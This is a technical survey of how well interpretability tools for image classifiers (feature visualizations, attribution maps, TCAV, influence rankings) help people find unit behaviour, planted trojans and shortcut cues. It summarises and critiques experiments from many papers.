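Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two photographs strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1. The other photograph activated it very weakly. Reference images for the same channel appeared at the sides, either feature visualizations made by Olah and colleagues' method or ImageNet photographs with extreme activations. The researchers had intended the ImageNet photographs as a simple baseline. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

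The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about CNNs did no better than those who didn't. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for visualizations and 73% for photographs.

So the visualizations contain usable information, but the photographs have an advantage in this task that has little to do with understanding the unit. For the snow unit described earlier, the most activating photographs all show huskies on snow. A participant who sees another husky on snow can match it to these photographs without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the snow.

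### Covering part of the picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which this kind of matching helps much less (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two versions, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. In one version the square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. People saw both versions and were asked to choose the one that still activated the unit more. For the husky photograph, they would have to know whether covering the dog or covering some of the snow reduces the activation more.

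Fifty online workers did the task with each kind of reference image, and two of the researchers did it with every kind. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Nine strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
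| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract reports 68% accuracy with visualizations. Always keeping the main object visible gives 63% without any knowledge of the unit, and so does always covering the more uniform area.

A simple model shows how small the gain is. Suppose a visualization reveals the answer on a share $k$ of trials and is useless on the rest, where people do as well as they would without it. Then

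$$k + 0.60\,(1-k) = 0.67$$

and $k$ is about 0.18, or roughly one trial in six. For the earlier task, with 50% as the unaided accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.64. Visualizations apparently help people much more to recognise the kind of picture a unit prefers than to work out which part of it matters.

The occlusion task has its own bias, because the square covers about a sixth of a 224-pixel picture. It can hide a dog's face but not a snowy background or a texture that fills the frame. People also tended to be more accurate when the two placements differed more in their effect on the activation, and on some trials that difference was small. People might do better with a more precise way of removing features.

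I think the fairest reading is that visualizations give people some information about what drives a unit, but no more than photographs do.

 

That counts against Olah and colleagues' argument that optimization separates causes from mere correlates. It doesn't show that the pictures are worthless, because people did very well on a few units.

### Newer networks and slightly harder questions

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have enough units to give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this by repeating the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

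Greater scale did not improve people's accuracy. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better with any other network than with GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), the oldest of the nine, and slightly worse with the newest designs. Visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although they were noticeably more helpful for that network than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

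The results were more worrying when the questions used less extreme photographs. Until then, the photographs people had to judge were the most extreme in the whole dataset. For two ResNet-50s, the researchers instead drew them from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The theorem about maxima and minima describes this weakness in the abstract.

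### A program that takes the test

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people.

Write $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the strongly and weakly activating photographs in a question, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the two sets of reference images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of a photograph to a set, the program's probability of a correct answer is

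$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. For example, suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.4, which is positive, so the program favours the right answer. The average of $p$ over 20 questions is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

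Across individual units, the score correlates with human accuracy at 0.80, about the highest possible given the noise in the human data. The score also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard, and a new experiment with 236 people confirmed these predictions.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the references. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. A ResNet-50's score peaked after the first pass through the training data and then declined. The researchers suggest that units first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones.

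The close match with human results supports the score but also raises doubts about the task. The program only compares how similar pictures look, without any information about which cue activates a unit, and this is enough to reproduce the human results. The task may therefore measure how similar the pictures that most activate a unit are to each other, more than whether people understand the unit.

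### From units to decisions

Someone who understands a unit perfectly may still know little about the classifier's decisions, since the unit may have no effect on them, like the background unit in the toy classifier. An engineer looking for a shortcut also has to work out which of thousands of units to examine. A more relevant test is to plant a cue that changes the network's decisions and see whether people can name it.

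Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans in an image classifier. Trojans are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. The researchers continued training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after changing a small share of the pictures. For instance, they pasted a smiley face into one picture in 3,000 and labelled those pictures "bullfrog". The finished network had 12 triggers, four of each of three types.

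| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style transfer over the whole picture | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Unlike an ordinary shortcut, a trojan is rare in the training data and doesn't help the network with normal pictures. But the researchers know what the trigger is and how strongly the network responds to it, so they can mark an explanation right or wrong.

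The study tested seven existing tools and two new ones. For each tool, 100 people saw ten of its pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Reconstructed triggers | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization, Fourier method | Pictures that maximize the class score or a hidden unit | Among the worst |
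| Feature visualization, drawn by a small network | Pictures that maximize the class score | Among the best |
| The same, for hidden units | Pictures that maximize units linked to the class | Worse than for the class score |
| Adversarial patches | Patches, optimized pixel by pixel, that cause the wrong answer | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Patches from an image generator that cause the wrong answer | Among the best |
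| SNAFUE | Real photographs that cause the wrong answer when pasted in | Among the best |
| All nine tools together | All of the above | Best, but not significantly |

With the best single tool, people identified the trigger 49% of the time overall. No tool reliably helped them identify the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, they identified the other eight about 67% of the time.

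Feature visualization can miss the trigger partly because the network has also learned what real bullfrogs look like. A picture that maximizes the "bullfrog" score can therefore show a frog and leave out the smiley face, much as the dog face hid the snow. Robust feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE look for something that makes the network label a picture of another object "bullfrog", which is closer to a test of what changes the decision. But this difference can't fully explain the results, because one form of class visualization was among the best tools and another among the worst. Both maximize the same score but construct the picture differently, so an engineer's chance of finding the trigger can depend on a technical choice that has nothing to do with the network.

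The failures on style triggers can't be due to the network relying on them only weakly. Elephant skin made the network classify 100% of test pictures as "ice cream", whereas the fork worked on only 31%. These failures are a serious gap because ImageNet networks also tend to follow texture in conflict tests.

The survey is easier than a real audit in some ways. Participants chose from a list, the tools were given the class to examine, and networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. But participants couldn't test their guesses on the network, which an engineer could do.

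Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution tools on pictures that contained the trigger patch. Most were little or no better at locating the patch than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

### Four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic challenge on the same network. Teams could use any method to find four more object triggers, which the organisers had kept secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on 18% to 40% of pictures.

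Two of the five teams found all four triggers, two found three, and one found only the spoon. One of the teams that found three used a version of feature visualization that rewards variety. Its developers had noticed that when a visualization only maximizes the class score, the class's ordinary features tend to obscure a trigger.

Of the two methods that found everything, one is TextCAVs, a concept test that takes a list of words and estimates how sensitive a class is to each. The other trains an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer without resembling the target class, and also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. The style triggers remained unsolved.

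This is the most encouraging result for interpretability tools here, since experts found weak triggers without a list of options. However, both winning methods compared the network with one that had no trojans. This comparison works well for a planted trigger but much less well for a shortcut in ImageNet itself. If every available network has learned to predict "cow" from grass, comparing two of them will not reveal that shortcut.

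### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether such a comparison works when the differences between networks are subtle. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting point and compared them with 24 abnormal ones. To plant a shortcut in four of the abnormal networks, they printed the number of the correct class in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training pictures.

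Four of the five methods were attribution maps. The fifth, Caricatures, is a feature visualization method that starts from a photograph and generates an image that exaggerates the photograph's activations in a chosen layer. For each method, the researchers measured how far a network's visualizations were from those of the normal networks, and divided this by the average distance among the normal networks. For example, if the average distance among the normal networks is 0.30, a network at a distance of 0.36 scores 1.2. A method counted as detecting a network if the network's average score was higher than that of all 12 normal ones.

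Every method detected most of the networks with obvious abnormalities, such as having been trained on very noisy pictures. These networks usually had lower accuracy, so an engineer would have noticed something wrong anyway. The methods were much worse at detecting networks with subtle abnormalities.

| Method | Hidden triggers | Printed class number | Blurred faces in training | One class missing from training |
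|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Denain and Steinhardt also mixed normal pictures with pictures that contained the cue, and checked whether those with the cue got higher scores. For the printed number, they tried Caricatures on seven layers of each of the four networks, and 25 of the 28 results were indistinguishable from chance. So even an engineer who had the relevant pictures would get little help from Caricatures in working out what was wrong.

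These tests measure the distance between images, so they don't directly show what a person would notice. A faint digit in the corner of a visualization would hardly change the distance, but an attentive engineer might spot it. In most other respects the tests are easier than real audits, where engineers rarely have a dozen normal networks of the same design to compare against. Denain and Steinhardt therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as only weak evidence for it.

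### A language model in the engineer's place

An automated auditor can test a guess immediately, which the survey participants couldn't do. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model as the auditor. The agent looks at the photographs that a classifier scores highest, guesses which cue matters, and generates or edits pictures to test the guess. It then makes ten pictures that should score high if the guess is right and ten that should score low. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, it starts another round.

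To score the agent, the researchers built 130 artificial classifiers with known cues, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the cue. The agent's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better with each round of testing. They also predicted the scores better than descriptions based only on the highest-scoring photographs, and better than those of a similar agent that doesn't check its conclusions. But when another language model compared the descriptions with the true answer, it chose the agent's only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

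Another ten classifiers used two cues each. The agent found both cues in four of the five classifiers that needed both together, but in only one of the five that accepted either. The toy classifier had the same redundancy problem. The researchers suggest that the agent stops looking after it finds one cue.

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so the same procedure would probably do better today. A better model wouldn't fix two limits of the benchmark. The instructions state that the classifier has a bias and list the likely kinds, and all 130 classifiers do have one, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a cue for a classifier without such a bias. The cues are also limited to those a person can describe and an image generator can draw, which excludes faint frequency patterns.

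## Planted shortcuts as a test of attribution maps and other explanations

In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a planted cue and then checked whether three standard kinds of explanation revealed it: attribution maps, a concept test called TCAV, and rankings of training examples. All three could confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspected, but none reliably exposed an unsuspected one. Attribution maps also seemed to point to the cue in networks that ignored it.

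### From scores to explanations

The value of a gradient map at pixel $i$ is $|\partial S/\partial x_i|$, where $S$ is the score of one class. The map measures only the effect of tiny changes in brightness, so it can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. For example, if $S=\min(x,1)$, where $x$ is the strength of a printed tag, the score rises until $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although removing the tag would lower the score from 1 to 0.

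Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from an empty baseline picture $\bar x$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the tag receives $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the whole score. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. These values depend on the choice of baseline, which is often a black picture. In that case the factor $x_i-\bar x_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels receive exactly zero even if the network relies on a black mark.

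Two other methods modify the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back from the score to the pixels.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. It gives each filter $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, which is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that filter's activations $A_k$. It then adds up the weighted activations at each position $p$ and keeps the positive part:

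$$\text{map}(p)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big)$$

For a 224×224-pixel image, that layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7×7 positions. Each corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square, so the map is coarse.

TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), works with concepts instead of pixels. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and other pictures for comparison. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations $h$ in a hidden layer, and its weights give a direction $v$. The class is sensitive to the concept in a given picture if moving $h$ slightly along $v$ raises the class score $S$, meaning $\nabla_h S\cdot v>0$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this holds.

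In the toy classifier $z=2s+3t+0b$, shape and texture both get a TCAV score of 100%. A cue with a weight of 0.01 would too, because the score depends only on the sign of a cue's effect. The unused background correctly gets 0%. But if the user's background examples mostly showed cats, the direction $v$ would include shape and texture, and the background would also score 100%.

Influence ranking estimates how the loss on a test picture $x_t$ would change if one training picture $x_i$ counted slightly more. The usual formula comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017):

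$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta\ell(x_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_i)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means the training picture helped. If all the most influential pictures show a hospital tag, an engineer has reason to investigate whether the network relies on the tag.

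### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some maps hardly depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map even after all the trained weights had been replaced. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input image.

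Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. A map that traces every edge in a picture will also trace a printed tag, whether or not the network uses the tag.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the test's outcome depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation both passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method can't locate a cue.

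### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted the letters "MGH" (a hospital tag), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background in the training images of one class. For example, the tag marked hand X-rays of children before puberty. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50.

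To test whether a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They treated a network as reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% of the answers switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

This is a demanding test of reliance, because the network has to predict the age group indicated by the tag even though the bones indicate a different one. The comparison did not include networks in between, which might use a tag only when the X-ray is unclear. Such networks may well be more common in practice.

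The researchers scored the attribution maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they considered 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. If a network relies on the cue, its ideal map highlights only the cue. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| What the researchers compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
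|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: reliant network's map with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: clean network's map of a tagged picture with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown tag: reliant network's map with clean network's map, no tag in the picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Known blur: reliant network's map with the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

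When the tag is in the picture, the maps of reliant networks resemble the ideal map fairly well, but those of clean networks resemble it almost as closely. The average difference in similarity across the three datasets and four methods is only 0.08. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps of clean networks were closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of reliant networks (0.71).

Comparing the two networks' maps on X-rays without a tag simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. If the maps are very similar, she will have no warning of the shortcut. Guided Backpropagation's maps are very similar, with a score of 0.75. The other methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, yet the researchers conclude that these maps give no warning either.

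The comparison lacks a baseline for the similarity between two clean networks. The reliant network stands out clearly if that similarity is 0.8, but not if it is also about 0.37. Denain and Steinhardt included such a baseline, and in their test integrated gradients flagged every network trained with a printed class number.

SSIM is also a poor test of whether a map highlights a small tag. It compares small windows and averages the results, and two blank windows match perfectly. If the tag and its surroundings take up 5% of the picture, a blank map scores at least 0.95 against the ideal map. A clean network's score of 0.56 therefore doesn't prove that its map highlights the tag.

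### How a clean network can raise an alarm

A "clean" network here is one whose answer rarely changes when the tag appears. The tag can still move the class score, which is what the maps explain, so the gradient at the tag need not be zero. In the toy classifier, flipping the shape moved the score by 4 without ever changing the answer. Some of the false alarms may therefore correctly reflect a weak effect.

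Other false alarms come from the methods themselves. The corner of an X-ray is usually black and a tag is usually white, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value can make the tag show up in the map even when the gradient is tiny. Rescaling each map before displaying it, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did, also hides how small the original values were.

### Why blur was hardest

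Blur is an absence of fine detail, and gradient maps are bad at showing absences. Suppose a network detects blur from the differences between neighbouring pixels in a row:

$$S=-\sum_n (x_{n+1}-x_n)^2$$

The score is highest when the row is smooth. The gradient at pixel $n$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_n}=2\,(x_{n-1}+x_{n+1}-2x_n)$$

At a sharp edge, where brightness jumps from 0 to 100, the gradient is 200 on one side and −200 on the other. If blur spreads the same jump over ten steps of 10, the gradient is 0 along the slope and ±20 at its ends. For a sharp dog on a blurred background, the map is therefore bright along the dog's outline and nearly blank in the background, even though the background produced the answer. An engineer relying on this map would wrongly conclude that the network recognises dogs.

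Integrated gradients with a black baseline still leaves the blurred background blank, because it multiplies the same gradient by half of each pixel's brightness. A black image is also an odd baseline for "no blur", since it is perfectly smooth.

The measured drop for blur is less certain than the table suggests, because a second table in Adebayo and colleagues' appendix, apparently for the same comparison, gives the maps scores of 0.49 to 0.92 on blur. However, TCAV also missed the blur, and the researchers cite a separate 2021 assessment that found attribution maps ineffective for cues people can't easily see.

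### Concept tests and training examples

For the hand X-rays, the medical concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. The researchers compared networks' concept scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. TCAV revealed the reliance when they included the tag or the stripes as a concept, but when they used only the medical concepts, the scores of reliant and clean networks did not differ significantly. With so few concepts, this is fairly weak evidence that there was no difference.

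TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, so it is a reasonable way to check for a shortcut that someone already suspects. A related method, ACE, is meant to work without a suspected shortcut. It cuts pictures into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures the researchers tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

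Influence ranking revealed all three cues, including blur, when the test picture contained the cue. In those cases, more of the top-ranked training pictures also contained it. With ordinary test pictures, the ranking showed no significant sign of the shortcut.

A common quality check for such rankings measures how many of the top-ranked pictures belong to the test picture's own class. Scores on this check improved when the network relied on a shortcut, so an engineer who went by them would have trusted the defective network more.

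The researchers computed influence using linear models trained to imitate the networks, because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the networks, so some of the ranking's failures could come from imperfect imitation.

### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Each participant saw its predictions with one kind of explanation or none, and answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

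| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the network that relied on the planted shortcut. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations works without a warning.

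This slightly understates how well SmoothGrad and TCAV did. People who saw these explanations without a warning gave the clean network a median rating of 4 and the network that relied on the cue a median of 3, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. So the explanations apparently made some people more doubtful, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anyone from deploying the classifier. The ratings also don't show whether people had identified the cue.

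### Replacing the engineer with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that nobody can tell a good score from a bad one on these measures. They compared an ideal heat map, which always marks what the network uses, with a heat map of pure noise. When the cue was known, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images score below 0.001, so the measure probably depends heavily on how the software scales the maps. Scores for different kinds of explanation also have different units, so they can't be used to judge whether heat maps work better than concept tests.

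Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier, in place of an engineer, to judge from an explanation whether a network relies on a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all from different random starting points. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new pictures from the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

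The idea comes from information theory. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 bits if reliant and clean networks produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 bit if they never produce the same one. For this task, no classifier can get its average loss (the cross-entropy, in bits) below

$$1-D_{\text{JS}}$$

A very good classifier's loss therefore shows how much the explanations reveal about the shortcut. In practice, the classifiers weren't good enough to make this estimate reliable, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

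They planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole picture in two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
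| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. The most surprising result came from 3dshapes pictures without the cue and outside its class. The classifier was right on at least 98% of their heat maps, although the researchers could see nothing unusual in the maps.

This shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut even when the cue is absent from the picture, but not that anyone could use them to find an unknown cue, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on that same cue. A fairer test of the unknown case would train the classifier on networks with square and stripe cues and test it on networks with noise cues. If it succeeded, it would have learned a general sign of shortcut reliance.

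Judging an explanation by how much information it contains is also a lenient test. A full list of a network's weights would contain all the information about its shortcuts, and a good enough classifier could get a high EDS from it, but engineers would not consider it an explanation. Cardozo and colleagues accept much of this. They say that people often cannot see the information in an explanation, and they call for methods to extract it.

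### Classifiers built to explain themselves

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) compared explanations of a standard ResNet-50 with those of Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. Attri-Net generates a map for each disease, and a simple logistic regression makes the prediction from that map. The explanation is therefore part of the computation rather than an approximation added later. However, the map is generated by a neural network that is no easier to follow than any other.

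The task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The researchers added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the bottom to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays that showed this condition. When all of these X-rays had the cue, both classifiers performed almost perfectly on test X-rays with the same cue.

Their main measure, which is simpler than SSIM, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the map. A second measure compares the maps for the same X-ray with and without the cue. These maps should differ if the cue changed the prediction.

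SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP hides patches of the picture in many combinations and estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. It was extremely good at finding the tag, which fits inside a patch, but struggled with the thin lines. Only Attri-Net showed the lines in a way people could easily interpret. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training pictures contained the cue.

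Sun and colleagues expect a score of 0 for networks trained without the cue, but they evaluate only pictures whose prediction changes when the cue is added. If they applied this rule to those networks too, the cue did affect the predictions, and a map that highlights it would be correct. The result for Guided Backpropagation would then be slightly weaker evidence against the method than it seems.

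The study supports using SHAP to look for small marks, and it weakens any claim that attribution maps fail in general. It doesn't test the case where the cue is unknown, because every picture it evaluates contains the cue at some point and the measure uses the cue's location. The evidence for interpretable classifiers comes from only one design.

### Pixels of the training images

An ordinary attribution map can't highlight a cue that isn't in the picture. This is a serious limitation when a network makes a mistake because its usual shortcut is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) addresses this by mapping the pixels of training pictures instead.

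They first score how similarly a training picture and a test picture would change the network's weights. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They then compute how the score depends on each pixel of the training picture:

$$\text{map}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{\text{train}}}\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(x_{\text{test}}),\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_{\text{train}})\big)$$

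To test the method, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, using training pictures of sheep that had a red square in the corner. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the problem. The new method picked out a training picture of a sheep with a red square, and its map highlighted the square. An engineer could use this result to trace the mistake to the cue without suspecting anything beforehand.

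Two further experiments support the method. In the first, Bacha and George trained a network for one extra step on a training picture, keeping only the top 20% of its pixels. This lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. In the second, they planted a coloured square in a growing share of dog pictures. As the network came to rely on the square, more of the map's strongest pixels fell inside it.

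False alarms are still possible, though, as a linear classifier shows. Describe each picture by two numbers, one for the animal and one for the square. The test sheep is (1, 0) and the training sheep is $(a,p)=(1,1)$. In a linear classifier, the loss gradient is a multiple of these numbers, so the cosine is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+p^2}}$$

Its derivatives are 0.35 for the animal and −0.35 for the square, whatever weights the classifier has learned. The map marks the square because the two pictures differ there, and it would mark the square as strongly as the animal even if the classifier gave the square no weight.

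In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the weights of later layers, so the map may be more accurate. A good control would put the square on half the training pictures of every class, so that it's common but doesn't help predict the class. The experiment with dogs includes a network trained without squares, but the map has no square to highlight in that network's training pictures.

### Comparing many pictures or many networks

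Other recent methods look for patterns across a dataset. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group pictures by their activations at several layers. They trained a small network on pictures of cats, usually with a red patch, and dogs, usually with a blue one. The network was 96.5% accurate on similar pictures but 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it relied on the patches.

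Of the 10,000 grouped pictures, 4,578 followed the same path through the clusters. All but 2 of these had a blue patch, and 52 were cats. The groups therefore followed patch colour more closely than species, and an engineer looking through them would notice the patches without having to specify the cue in advance. The drop in accuracy established that the network relies on patch colour, since the grouping shows only that the network encodes it.

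*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests for shortcuts more indirectly. As a network relies more on a shortcut, it should depend less on genuine concepts, and a good concept test should detect that drop even if nobody has named the shortcut. The paper varied the share of training pictures with a planted shortcut from 0% to 100%. Its own method tracked the change well, with correlations of 0.85 on pictures of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. An older method based on concept vectors moved in the wrong direction on faces (−0.84), because its scores rose sharply for the network trained entirely on pictures with the shortcut. This approach is most useful for comparing several versions of a network, so it is less useful to an engineer who has only one finished network.

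Finding a shortcut with heat maps also requires experts to go through large sets of them by hand, as *RoentMod* (2025) points out in its work on chest X-rays. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) automates part of this work. It divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that combining maps across a dataset assumes the shortcut is always in the same place, so it groups maps with similar patterns instead. Either approach could make a faint but consistent tag easier to notice, but they can't recover a cue that the individual maps don't show, such as a blurred background, which gradient maps may miss.

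## Shortcuts that explanation tools did find

Explanation tools have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. The best-known is a copyright tag that led a classifier to label images "horse". *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how heat maps revealed the tag, and how sorting many heat maps by computer then revealed a second shortcut that people had overlooked.

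### A tag in the corner

The "horse" classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design, rather than a neural network. It measures the directions of edges in small patches, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and adds up the results with learned weights. The researchers compared it with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. On horses the two scored almost the same (80.5% and 81.6% average precision), so the scores did not show that they worked differently.

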